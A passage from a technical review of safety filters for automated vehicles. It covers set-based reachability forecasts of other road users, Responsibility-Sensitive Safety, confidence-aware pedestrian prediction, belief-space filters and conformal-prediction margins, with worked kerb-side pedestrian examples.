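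Althoff and Magdici tested the sets on 1,074 vehicles recorded on a Los Angeles highway, looking 2 s ahead, and none left its set. By the rule of three used earlier for error-free tests, up to about one vehicle in 360 could still leave its set. They had also set the acceleration limit at 10 m/s², close to what tyres can deliver, so ordinary drivers were unlikely to exceed it. The test provides little evidence about junctions and none about pedestrians. To check that the sets were not needlessly large, they steered a detailed simulation of a BMW through many manoeuvres, and it got close to the edges of the sets.

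### Traffic rules and the people who break them

Koschi and Althoff (2017), in *SPOT*, turned the method into an open-source tool and specified what happens when a driver breaks a rule. The tool drops the broken assumption for that driver only:

| Assumption | Evidence against it | What the tool then assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 1.2 times the limit | A higher measured speed | The factor rises by the measured speed divided by the limit |
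| The vehicle does not reverse | A negative speed | It may reverse |
| It uses only lanes in its own direction | It has entered a lane with another direction | It may enter neighbouring lanes of either direction |
| Engine power limits acceleration at speed | Harder acceleration | The engine sets no limit |

The tool has no such response for the 8 m/s² limit on acceleration, which Koschi and Althoff treat as a physical constraint that nobody can violate. But the limit depends on how much grip the tyres are assumed to have on the road, and the 2016 paper assumed more grip. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² would leave the set. Their later version, *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (2020), has a parameter for adjusting this limit too.

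A bigger weakness is that the tool restores a movement only after a road user has made it. Suppose an automated car and an oncoming car are both travelling at 12 m/s when the oncoming car crosses the centre line. The automated car needs 15.6 m and 2.3 s to stop, and the other car covers 27.6 m in that time. If they are less than 43 m apart at the crossing, the tool enlarges the set too late for the automated car to stop before they meet. The automated car may be able to swerve, but that isn't guaranteed.

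Koschi, Pek and colleagues (2018) developed a separate set for pedestrians in *Set-based prediction of pedestrians in urban environments considering formalized traffic rules*. In a later version, pedestrians have a maximum speed and acceleration, and they stay off the road except in three cases. They may use crossings, cross the road roughly at right angles if they are walking towards it, and use a strip at its edge if they are walking alongside it. The pedestrian in the kerb example is standing still, which fits none of these exceptions as worded, so a filter that followed the rules literally would exclude the step into the road that it most needs to consider.

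### Legal safety and the fallback trajectory

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) built a complete predictive filter on these sets. It aims for what they call legal safety, which means the car never collides as long as other road users obey traffic rules, though someone who breaks the rules could still hit it.

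The filter checks only the first part of the planner's trajectory and a fallback that continues from it to a standstill in a permitted place, such as the rightmost lane well away from a junction. Both must stay clear of every set computed for other road users. Like other predictive filters, it keeps to the last approved trajectory and its fallback until a new one passes.

The researchers recorded real traffic from a BMW and ran the filter on the recordings afterwards, in cycles of 0.6 s. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, reprints the study with a third scenario:

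| Scenario | What the filter did |
|---|---|
| Left turn across a cyclist and oncoming cars | Stopped the car before the junction, then let it turn once the cyclist had passed |
| Pedestrian looking at a phone walks into the road | Rejected three proposals in a row and slowed the car behind the pedestrian |
| Lane change in front of a faster car | Kept a way back to the old lane ready, but never needed it |

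They repeated the first two scenarios with a planner that ignored all other road users. The filter still prevented every collision, but had to brake at up to 6 m/s² before the left turn. In the pedestrian scenario, this planner drove 5% faster on average than a normal one, probably because it accelerated harder between interventions.

The study is good evidence that the filter can make up for a poor planner, but weaker evidence that the sets contain what people do. Before the man with the phone stepped out, the researchers had switched off the assumption that pedestrians stay off the road, but only for him, because he looked inattentive. On a real drive, other software would have to notice that he was distracted, which is again a forecast of behaviour. Pek and colleagues suggest the blunter option of assuming that any child, or any pedestrian, may cross near a school.

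### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a better-known set of assumptions about other drivers. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Instead of computing all future positions, RSS defines safe distances and says how a car must respond when it no longer has them. The minimum gap behind another vehicle is

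$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, after which it brakes at $b_r$ or harder. The front car travels at $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_f$.

Let both cars travel at 12 m/s. The rear car has the brakes of the kerb example (0.3 s and 6 m/s²) and may accelerate at 3 m/s² until they take effect. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the gap must be

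$$3.6+0.1+13.9-9.0=8.6\ \text{m}.$$

If the front car is assumed to brake at no more than 6 m/s², the formula gives a following distance of only 5.6 m. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², a rear car that has obeyed the formula throughout still hits it at a closing speed of nearly 6 m/s.

SPOT also has a safe-distance rule, but uses it to remove the space just ahead of and behind the automated car from other drivers' sets, because cutting in there is illegal. For two cars at 12 m/s with a response time of 0.3 s, its formula gives 3.6 m. A smaller distance is more cautious here because it removes less space from the danger area, so using the 8.6 m from RSS in SPOT would make the filter less safe.

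Pek and colleagues object that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) cannot rule out collisions caused by the automated car, because other road users may not follow the common-sense rules it assumes. That is true, but their own guarantee has a similar gap, since it no longer holds when somebody breaks the law. The two methods differ mainly in how much of other road users' behaviour they cover before their guarantees stop holding.

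### Reasonable and physical worst cases

Neither approach covers everything a road user could physically do, and nor does IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. It lists the assumptions that a safety model must make about reasonably foreseeable behaviour in common scenarios, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move. It leaves others to choose the values, so two companies can follow it while assuming quite different walking speeds. An assessor should therefore ask for the values and the data behind them.

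Koschi explains that a purely physical worst case is unusable on a road because an oncoming car can always swerve across the centre line, so the automated car could never safely pass one on a two-lane road. He therefore assumes that other road users' behaviour is both physically possible and legal, with some allowance for common offences such as slight speeding.

A "reasonable worst case" offers weaker protection than one based on physical limits, although its name doesn't make this clear. Under reasonable limits, a person who runs or ignores a red light can be enough to cause a collision, whereas under physical limits it would take a faulty measurement, a mistake in the model or a bug. The excluded movements are not always rare, either. Many people cross between junctions, so a set based on the law can omit a movement that an ordinary learned forecaster would rate as fairly likely.

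### The pedestrian at the kerb, seen and unseen

The walking speed that an engineer assumes also limits how fast the car can drive. Let the pedestrian stand a distance $g$ from the car's path and walk at up to $w$. The car, with response time $\delta$ and braking $b$, can wait until it is just one stopping distance away. If the pedestrian is still standing there, the car needs another $\delta+v/2b$ seconds to reach their line, and they need $g/w$ to reach its path. The car can therefore pass without any intervention if

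$$v\le 2b\left(\frac{g}{w}-\delta\right).$$

The table applies this using the brakes from the kerb example. The third column adds an invented limit of 3 m/s² on how quickly a standing person can accelerate. The last column covers a person already walking out from behind a parked car whose side is 1 m from the path.

| Assumed maximum speed | Visible, 2 m away, at full speed at once | Visible, 2 m away, limited acceleration | Hidden, emerging 1 m away |
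|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 20.4 m/s | 22.4 m/s | 8.4 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | 12.4 m/s | 15.4 m/s | 4.4 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 8.4 m/s | 12.4 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 4.4 m/s | 10.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

These speeds only ensure that the front of the car gets past first.

If the person's top speed is assumed to be 2 m/s, whether a car travelling at 12 m/s has to intervene depends only on the acceleration limit. The limit also makes the choice of top speed matter less, because nobody gets far above 3 m/s within 2 m of a standing start. But the filter can use the limit only if it can reliably detect that the person is standing still.

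The software has no measurements of road users it can't see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) extended set-based checks to hidden areas. Koschi and Althoff (2020) place imaginary road users, which they call phantoms, wherever the edge of the car's view crosses a lane or footpath. A phantom pedestrian may face any direction and have any speed up to the maximum. A phantom vehicle may be stationary just beyond a bend, or approaching from a side road at any speed the rules permit. The software then forecasts phantoms as it does visible road users, and deletes those that pose no additional threat.

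The map determines where phantoms can appear and move. By default, pedestrians are allowed on pavements and crossings, and the engineer has to add other areas or sources, such as a doorway. A gap between parked cars is neither, so a filter using the default map could model hidden pedestrians and still miss a child who runs out between stopped cars, as one did in Santa Monica.

Adding every such gap forces the car to drive very slowly. A hidden pedestrian moving at 2 m/s limits the car to 2.4 m/s, about 9 km/h, past every parked car. For a child running at 3 m/s, the limit is 0.4 m/s, which is impractical. A usable filter must either assume that hidden people move more slowly or accept some risk. It can also steer the car farther from the parked cars, since one more metre of clearance raises the limit from 2.4 to 8.4 m/s for a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s.

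### Two recorded failures

In the Cruise crash of June 2022, a speeding car approached in a lane for buses and right turns, then went straight on. SPOT's sets would probably have covered that movement, because they include lane changes into any neighbouring lane with the same direction. This requires the map to show a through lane next to the turn lane at that point. If the map only connected the turn lane to the side street, the sets would not have included going straight until the driver did it.

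The sets would also have accounted for the car's speed. A driver going 40 mph in a 25 mph zone has already broken the speed assumption, so the tool raises the speeding factor from 1.2 to 2.8, which allows for speeds up to 70 mph. If the left turn takes 4 s, the filter then requires about 114 m of clear road before it allows the turn to start, compared with 54 m for a driver who stays within 1.2 times the limit. The acceleration circle would have excluded the immediate sharp turn that the car was going too fast to make.

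A traffic rule could still have removed one of the two options. In the left-turn scenario of Pek and colleagues, the filter excluded a right turn by an oncoming car because it would illegally obstruct the automated car. Cruise's software predicted that turn, so a filter with this rule would have guarded against the movement that happened but not the one the software predicted. An engineer who wants protection against both has to leave the rule out.

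A set computed for vehicles with rolling wheels could fail to contain the towed pickup's motion, but the acceleration circle doesn't depend on how the wheels move. The lane calculation also does better than expected, because the tool counts every lane that a vehicle partly occupies, and the pickup stuck out into the lane the Waymo cars were using.

Coverage fails if the software infers the direction of travel from the direction the body points. Suppose the pickup moves at 5 m/s with its body 30° out of line with its path. If the software correctly treats the pickup as moving backwards, its velocity estimate is wrong by 2.6 m/s. With an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², the true centre then falls outside the set by at most 0.4 m, which a modest margin would cover. If the software treats the pickup as moving forwards, the error is 9.7 m/s, and the true centre is outside the set for the first 2.4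 s, by up to 5.8 m. Because the set grows slowly at first, it protects least against a wrong velocity in the first moments, when the car has the least time to respond. A builder should measure the direction of motion separately from the direction of the body, and test the filter on vehicles where the two differ.

### Sets that leave no room to move

The usual objection is that the sets grow until they block every path. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) states that methods covering all possible manoeuvres guarantee safety but are overly conservative.

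One response is to keep the horizon short. Althoff and Magdici use ordinary forecasts to plan several seconds ahead and sets only for the next step and its fallback. This helps, but the horizon has to last until the car reaches a safe state. If that state is a standstill, the car in the kerb example needs 2.3 s to stop from 12 m/s, and by then the circle around another car has a radius of 21 m. From 30 m/s it needs 5.3 s, and the radius is 112 m. On a fast road, traffic rules and lane boundaries therefore have to provide most of the limits on where the other car could be.

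Frequent re-planning is a stronger reply. When the car is 20 m from the pedestrian at the kerb, it can rule out an intervention only if the pedestrian walks at no more than 1.2 m/s. If it checks again at the last safe moment, 15.6 m away, it can tolerate 1.54 m/s. This requires a fast filter. The full check by Pek and colleagues took 177 ms on average, during which a car at 12 m/s travels 2.1 m. In a separate paper, Pek criticised earlier methods as too slow for planners that update 20 times a second. The 2020 forecast by Koschi and Althoff can run 50 times a second, but that figure excludes the search for a fallback.

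The sets can also shrink when the software considers road users together. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff do this for vehicles that block each other. For example, a car can't drive through a stationary one, so the space beyond the stationary car may be free. This reduction is safer than most because it relies on physics rather than on road users behaving well.

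### Combining sets with learned forecasts

Several groups use observed behaviour to make the sets smaller. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* adapts them to how a road user has been moving. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) computes each set from the previous one:

$$R_i=(A R_{i-1}\oplus B\hat U)\cap X.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ describe how a vehicle moves, $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other, and $X$ contains the permitted states. If $\hat U$ contains all the accelerations the vehicle is capable of, the result is the full reachable set. The planner uses a smaller $\hat U$, so the guarantee no longer holds if the driver takes an action outside $\hat U$. *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains a model to output the set directly, rewarding sets that contain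 the true path and cover little area. How often the set contains the true path is then a statistical result, and it can drop under distribution shift.

Other designs keep the set unchanged and use learning elsewhere. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to choose a driving action, such as following the car ahead, and then computes whether the car can carry it out while obeying the traffic rules and staying clear of the set-based forecasts. It uses likely paths to help account for interaction, but checks safety against the sets. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) combines reachable sets for the car's own movement with learned decisions, and lists dependence on accurate forecasts, memory use and computing time as open problems in this line of research.

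The most important distinction is whether the learned part can remove movements from the set or only add them. Hu's filter (2026) removes them when it drops a low-probability hypothesis, and most of the trials in which it was wrong ended unsafely. In the scenario with the phone, a forecaster that can only add movements might have given the man a 5% chance of stepping out, and the filter could have added that path to a legal set that excluded it. If such a forecaster is wrong, the car brakes unnecessarily or gains no extra protection, but it keeps the protection the set already gave. Because the set can only get larger, this arrangement doesn't help a car that already has too little room.

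### Use on real roads

Public evidence for full set-based filters comes from test vehicles. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7 Series, some of them against simulated vehicles and pedestrians. These tests show that the computations can run in a car. A hundred tests are far too few to show how often real people leave the predicted sets, and the researchers who designed the method also chose the scenarios.

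RSS has come closer to commercial use, since Mobileye presents it as part of its driving systems. An assessor therefore has reason to ask which limits are set in the vehicle and how often road users in the company's own recordings exceed them. A company with a large fleet could answer quickly by repeating the highway test of Althoff and Magdici on its own data and including pedestrians and cyclists.

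## Adjusting caution to how well the forecast fits

Confidence-aware filters fall between trusting a forecast and guarding against a full worst-case set. After each measurement, the software checks how much probability the forecast gave to the movement the person actually made. It uses the forecast unchanged while the fit is good and widens it when the fit is poor.

### The confidence parameter

Most versions start from the noisily rational model of cognitive science, in which people usually choose actions that serve their goals, but not always the best ones. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write the probability of action $u$ at position $x$ as

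$$P(u\mid x;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

$Q(x,u)$ is the value of action $u$ to the person, for example the negative of the length of the shortest walk to their goal that starts with $u$. At $\beta=0$, every action is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, almost all the probability moves to the best action.

Fisac and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as confidence in the model, rather than as how rational the person is, which is the usual interpretation. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational to a robot that hasn't detected the spill.

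Suppose a pedestrian can stand still or step in one of four directions. Standing still has a value of 0 and each step a value of −1. With $\beta=4.6$, the model gives standing still a probability of 0.96 and each step 0.01. With $\beta=0$, which here means "model unreliable", all five actions have a probability of 0.2. The software starts by giving "unreliable" a probability of 10%. If the pedestrian then steps towards the road, Bayes' rule gives

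$$P(\text{unreliable}\mid\text{step})=\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.01}\approx 69\%.$$

A second step raises this to 98%. The software makes a forecast with each value of $\beta$ and weights each forecast by the probability of that value. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values were enough.

Evidence can also build up in the forecast's favour. If the pedestrian first stands still for 1 s while the software takes ten measurements, the probability of "unreliable" falls to about one in 58 million. It then takes six steps towards the road to bring it above 50%. No one should be that sure that a person won't change their mind, so the software has to forget, meaning that it gives older measurements less weight. Fisac and colleagues let the belief drift back towards uniform between measurements. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura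 and Bansal, 2022) mixes a fixed share of the starting belief back in each time. With a share of 10%, the first step after a long wait raises the probability to 20% and the second to 82%. An assessor should therefore ask for the forgetting rate as well as the starting belief.

### Tests with flying robots and walking people

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small quadcopter flying past a replay of each one. They compared an adjustable $\beta$ with two fixed values, one low (0.05) and one high (10):

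| Setting | Distance kept from the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a goal the robot knew | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Detour around a spill the robot had not detected | Larger with adjustable $\beta$ than with either fixed value | Shorter than with either fixed value |
| Walk to two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter than with either fixed value |

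Adjusting $\beta$ thus helped when the model was wrong and did no harm when it was right. But a replayed person cannot react to the robot, and the experimental conditions were unusually good for the software. Motion-capture cameras measured each person about 235 times a second, and the robot's planning speed was at most 0.25 m/s, a quarter of walking pace. The planner also compared only the riskiest moment of each plan with its 1% collision limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the risk of the whole plan, and rely on frequent replanning to compensate. A car at 12 m/s has much less time to replan than a slow quadcopter.

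They also flew a real quadcopter around a person. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) developed the analysis further, connected it to reachability and gave another demonstration with a quadcopter and a pedestrian. It describes the resulting paths as collision-free with a chosen probability "to a good approximation". These demonstrations show that the method runs in real time, but there are too few of them to measure how often it fails.

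With several people around, computing time and excess caution both become problems. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, solved the first by running the calculation on a graphics processor, which produced 125 forecasts a second for one person. They then drove a wheeled robot at up to 1.1 m/s among as many as five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 m. The forecasts covered most of the free floor, which made the robot too cautious, so they removed fast movements from the forecast of anyone the camera detected as stationary. That made the robot usable, but on a street the same change would leave out a standing pedestrian's sudden step off the kerb. They also report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour.

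### Low confidence is not a worst case

In the test with the spill, the robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the one that adjusted its confidence. A plausible reason is that $\beta=0$ describes someone who picks a new direction at random at every step, and such a person stays close to where they started.

Take the pedestrian at the kerb, 2 m from the path of a car that will arrive in 1.67 s. Suppose they move at 2 m/s and pick a random direction every 0.1 s. By the time the car arrives, their movement towards the road has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

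$$0.2\sqrt{\frac{16.7}{2}}\approx0.58\ \text{m}.$$

The probability that they have covered 2 m is well under 0.1%. A filter with a 1% limit therefore lets the vehicle drive on, even though the software assigns no confidence to its forecast. The decision shouldn't depend on the length of a time step, but if the engineer had chosen steps of 0.5 s, the probability would be about 5% and the same filter would make the vehicle brake.

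Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, avoid the problem by using probabilities only to sort actions into likely and unlikely ones:

$$U(z)=\{u: P(u\mid z)\ge\delta\}.$$

The forecast contains every position the person could reach through actions in $U(z)$, even if the whole sequence of actions is improbable. The state $z$ combines the person's position with the software's current belief about them, because each action would also change that belief and therefore which actions count as likely next. If walking in every direction passes the threshold $\delta$, the person at the kerb can keep walking towards the road, and the forecast is as wide as the full worst-case set.

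In one test, the model assumed that a person would head for one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. An ordinary Bayesian forecast assigned too little probability to the space straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. The set-based version included that space, and the robot went around. This protection holds only if every action that is likely enough under the person's true behaviour also passes the threshold under the software's belief. A high $\delta$, or a belief that is badly wrong, can exclude the dangerous action again.

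The same calculation can estimate how long the software takes to recognise what someone is doing. In one example, the software starts by assigning a 90% probability to a person moving at random, when they are actually walking almost straight. It takes 3.2 to 11.2 s to assign 90% to the correct behaviour, depending on how clearly the person's movements distinguish the two. A car at 12 m/s travels 38 to 134 m in that time, so the extra caution could easily last for the whole encounter.

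### Narrower sets for other cars

Li and colleagues narrow the set of actions by choosing a precomputed safety table for the forecast driving mode. In five of six simulated cases, the car strayed 15% to 37% less from its planned path than it did with a table for the full physical range of actions. In the sixth, it strayed 69% more. The car moved to the edge of the road to avoid the other car, and the controller for kerbs then took over and forced it further off course.

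The table depends only on the forecast, and nothing checks whether the other driver is following that forecast. An engineer could add a check that switches to the full-range table when the other car's measured acceleration or turning rate leaves the range of the selected mode. But a position that is safe under the narrower table may already be unsafe under the full-range one, so the switch may come too late to avoid a collision.

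Nakamura and Bansal do check the fit, and they do so for a learned forecaster, Trajectron++. It outputs a normal distribution over another driver's steering and acceleration. They divide the variance by $\beta$, which ranges from 1 at full confidence down to 0.03, and compute a reachable set from the widened range of actions. A neural network trained in advance supplies the set in about 4 ms. They picked two unusual scenes from nuScenes, with the automated car travelling at 21 m/s:

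| Other driver | Conflict found without the confidence check | Conflict found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane | 10.5 m before the stop line; collision | 52.5 m before it; stops in time |
| Moves off from a stop sign without yielding | 5.8 m before the stop line; collision | 47.8 m before it; stops in time |

The check gained about 2 s in each scene. In the second scene, the cars around the offending driver stayed still, and the forecaster wrongly predicted that this driver would too. Confidence in the forecast dropped sharply as soon as the driver's car moved.

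The scenes favour the method because both drivers revealed their intentions while the automated car was still far away. Nakamura and Bansal also tuned the lowest value of $\beta$ by hand on these two scenes and report no ordinary scenes, so the results don't show how often the check would cause unnecessary interventions.

Their widest forecast is also narrower than "no confidence" suggests. For each action, they keep only the central 7.5% of the probability. At $\beta=0.03$ that range becomes $1/\sqrt{0.03}\approx5.8$ times as wide, which still covers only about 41% of the original distribution at any single moment. The reachable set partly compensates by letting the driver hold an extreme action for all 3 s.

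Assessors comparing such filters should check whether a larger parameter value means more or less trust in the forecast. In *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023), a larger $\beta$ means less trust, and an infinite $\beta$ makes all accelerations equally likely.

### Planning for what the filter will learn

The filters above adjust to what the software has already observed. In 2023, Hu and four colleagues introduced the belief-space filter, which also takes account of what the software will observe next. Hu's 2026 paper adds a way to verify the filter. The software infers both whether a person crossing the road is on foot or on a Segway and which of nine points along the road's edge they are heading for. Each hypothesis has a range of velocities, and it becomes more probable the closer the measured velocity is to the middle of that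 range. The software drops the foot or Segway hypothesis when its probability falls below 20%.

The safety value has the same form as in ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with the belief added to the state:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{d\in \hat D(z)}V\big(F(z,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

$\hat D(z)$ contains the actions allowed by the remaining hypotheses, and $F$ updates both the positions and the probabilities. Suppose the car approaches someone who might be on foot or on a Segway. A filter that tracks only positions has to assume this uncertainty will last, so it slows the car immediately. The belief-space filter can let the car continue if the next few measurements will show which it is while there is still room to stop.

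The combined state has 18 dimensions, but exact calculation on a grid is practical only up to about seven, so Hu approximated $V$ with a neural network trained in simulation against an adversarial opponent. The filter was tested in 1,000 trials against such an opponent, and a trial counted as unsafe if the car hit the person or left the road. The car stayed safe in 94.3% of trials and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter trained the same way but without the belief, the car stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%.

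The gap in completed tasks is expected, because the second filter has to allow for more possible behavior by the opponent. The gap in safety is more surprising, because an exact worst-case filter that starts from a state it can defend would never fail against an opponent within its limits. The 22.3% of unsafe trials must therefore come from errors in training or from starting states that the filter could not defend. The comparison suggests that the belief-space filter is the better of two learned approximations, but not that narrower assumptions are safer in themselves.

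Because a neural network carries no proof, Hu tests the finished filter statistically, with a form of conformal prediction. The test simulates 20,000 encounters from random starts that the filter rates as safe, counts the unsafe ones, and calculates a safe rate that holds with 99.999% confidence. Since most failures followed a wrong inference, Hu also trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict where the inference would go wrong, and repeated the test without the starts it rejected:

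| | All starts rated safe | Only starts the classifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe encounters out of 20,000 | 438 | 107 |
| Certified safe rate | 97.34% | 99.21% |

Demanding a larger safety margin everywhere instead raised the certified rate only to 98.7%, and it made the filter reject many more starts.

The classifier rejected 4.67% of starts in a separate test. If it rejected the same share of the starts in the table, about a third of the rejected encounters would have ended unsafely. Most of the improvement therefore comes from handing off the hardest encounters, which Hu proposes to pass to a human driver or a more conservative filter. A human can hardly take over in the last second or two before a collision, so in a driverless car the conservative filter has to handle these encounters safely on its own.

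Hu states that the certified rate applies to encounters like the simulated ones, with the same opponent, and assumes that the filter's own actions do not change how those encounters unfold. Hu also says that the classifier's benefit depends on inference that is mostly right and a score that shows when it is wrong. Hu expects milder opponents to cause no more failures than the adversary did. That is plausible for people who stay within the modelled ranges, but it doesn't cover someone whose behaviour matches none of the hypotheses.

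### The pedestrian at the kerb, once they move

In the kerb example, the car is 20 m away, travelling at 12 m/s, and has 0.37 s to start braking. Suppose the software uses the five-action model above, measures ten times a second, and switches to a worst-case set when the probability of "unreliable" passes 50%. The pedestrian has been standing still for a second and now walks towards the road.

With forgetting, the brake command comes after two steps (0.2 s), and the car stops 2 m short of the pedestrian's line. Without forgetting, the command comes after six steps, and the car crosses that line at 5.8 m/s.

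Real measurements would take longer to reveal the movement. A person who accelerates at 3 m/s² moves only 6 cm in the first 0.2 s, and a perception system that is accurate to 10 cm can't distinguish that from standing still. If the two surprising measurements come at 0.3 and 0.4 s, the car crosses the line at 2.2 m/s. The car has to drive more slowly if it is to wait for this evidence. Adding 0.4 s to the response time in the formula for passing a visible pedestrian, with the same limit on acceleration, lowers the permitted speed from 12.4 to 7.6 m/s.

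If the car is only 15 m away when the pedestrian moves, it cannot stop in time even if the software detects the movement instantly. Only a filter that had already allowed for that movement could have slowed the car early enough.

The filter can also underestimate how fast a person might run. Suppose a person is standing 4 m from the car's path, and the filter considers only the foot and Segway hypotheses from Hu's example. The velocity ranges are centred on 0 m/s for walking and 4 m/s for the Segway, each with an invented standard deviation of 2 m/s. A single measurement of the person standing still reduces the probability of the Segway hypothesis from 50% to 12%, so the filter drops it and assumes a top speed of 2 m/s. At that speed the person needs 2 s to reach the car's path, and the car will have passed after 1.67 s, so the filter lets the car continue.

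The person then runs at 4 m/s and is in the path after 1.0 s. If they had been standing for a second and the software does not discount old measurements, it needs ten measurements at running speed, which also take 1.0 s, before it restores the wider range. The car is then 8 m away.

The software had assigned almost all the probability to the wrong hypothesis. The probabilities of the hypotheses always add up to 100%, so evidence that somebody is not on a Segway raises the probability that they will only walk. An engineer can add a hypothesis that anyone may run and prevent the filter from dropping it. For people on foot, that amounts to a fixed worst-case set with a higher speed limit.

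Estimating confidence in a forecast while driving works best when the mismatch between forecast and movement appears early and persists, as it did in Tempe. About 3 s before the SUV had to start braking, Uber's software first forecast that the woman would stay where she was, so continuously comparing the forecast with her movement could have detected the mismatch in time. But a confidence estimate based on her tracking history would have reset to its initial value each time the software changed her label.

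## Setting margins from past forecast errors

A confidence check widens a forecast only after someone has moved unexpectedly. An engineer can also add a margin in advance, based on how wrong the forecaster has been before. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that margin so that it covers the forecast error a chosen fraction of the time. It works with any forecaster, learned or not, and does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution.

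### The quantile rule

Take 199 recorded scenes that played no part in training the forecaster. In each one, measure the distance between the forecast position and the true position 1.67 s ahead, which is when the car in the kerb example reaches the pedestrian's line. Then sort the errors from smallest to largest. Suppose the target is 95% coverage, meaning that the true position falls inside the forecast region in 95% of cases. With $n$ scenes and a permitted miss rate $\delta$, the margin is the error with rank

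$$p=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil=\lceil 200\times0.95\rceil=190.$$

If the 190th smallest error is 0.9 m, the filter draws a circle of that radius around every forecast position.

The rule works because a new scene of the same kind adds a 200th error, which is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The new error therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 190 smallest.

"Of the same kind" refers to an assumption called exchangeability. If the 200 scenes were shuffled, nothing about them should reveal which one was new. The assumption fails if the calibration scenes come from a city and the new one from a rural road. It also fails if the 199 "scenes" are successive frames of one encounter, because they all show the same pedestrian. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) avoid the second problem in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* by taking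 only one moment from each simulated drive.

Even when the assumption holds, 95% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With any one set of 199 scenes, the true coverage will usually be between 92% and 98%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on vehicle forecasts from nuScenes, with 1,000 calibration samples and a 90% target. The rule met the target on average, but only about 55% of the calibration sets gave a margin that covered at least 90%. An engineer has just one calibration set, so it makes sense to choose a higher rank. With 199 scenes, the 194th smallest error gives at least 95% coverage with 90% confidence.

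The errors should also include cases where the software produced no forecast. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) counts a missing forecast as an infinite error. If the software loses the pedestrian in ten of the 199 scenes, the 190th error is infinite. This is the right result, because no margin can make up for the perception system's failures.

### Planners and filters that use the margin

Margins must hold throughout an encounter, so Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, divide the permitted miss rate by the number of time steps. With a permitted rate of 5% and 20 steps, each margin may fail in at most 0.25% of cases. At most 5% of encounters then include a failure, even if no two failures occur in the same encounter. The planner stays at least the safety distance plus the margin away from every forecast position.

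They first tested this on three simulated pedestrians, with 2,000 calibration scenes. Each margin was the fifth-largest error in the set. The margins held at every step in 498 of 500 new scenes. That is well above 95%, probably because errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, which the division does not account for.

The second test put a simulated car at a junction with four pedestrians. The car broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 5.4%. The researchers also relaxed the method by using the smallest margin found at any point in the drive for each look-ahead time, and by letting the planner come inside the margin so that it could always find a plan. The proof covers neither change, so this result only weakly supports the guarantee.

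In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) built the margins into a safety filter, a neural network trained to follow the main planner's path while staying outside the margins. The margins had a target coverage of 99%. The table gives results for 1,000 simulated runs among four other moving agents.

| Main planner | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Average time to goal |
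|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, without filter | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| Learned, with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| Rule-based, without filter | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| Rule-based, with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

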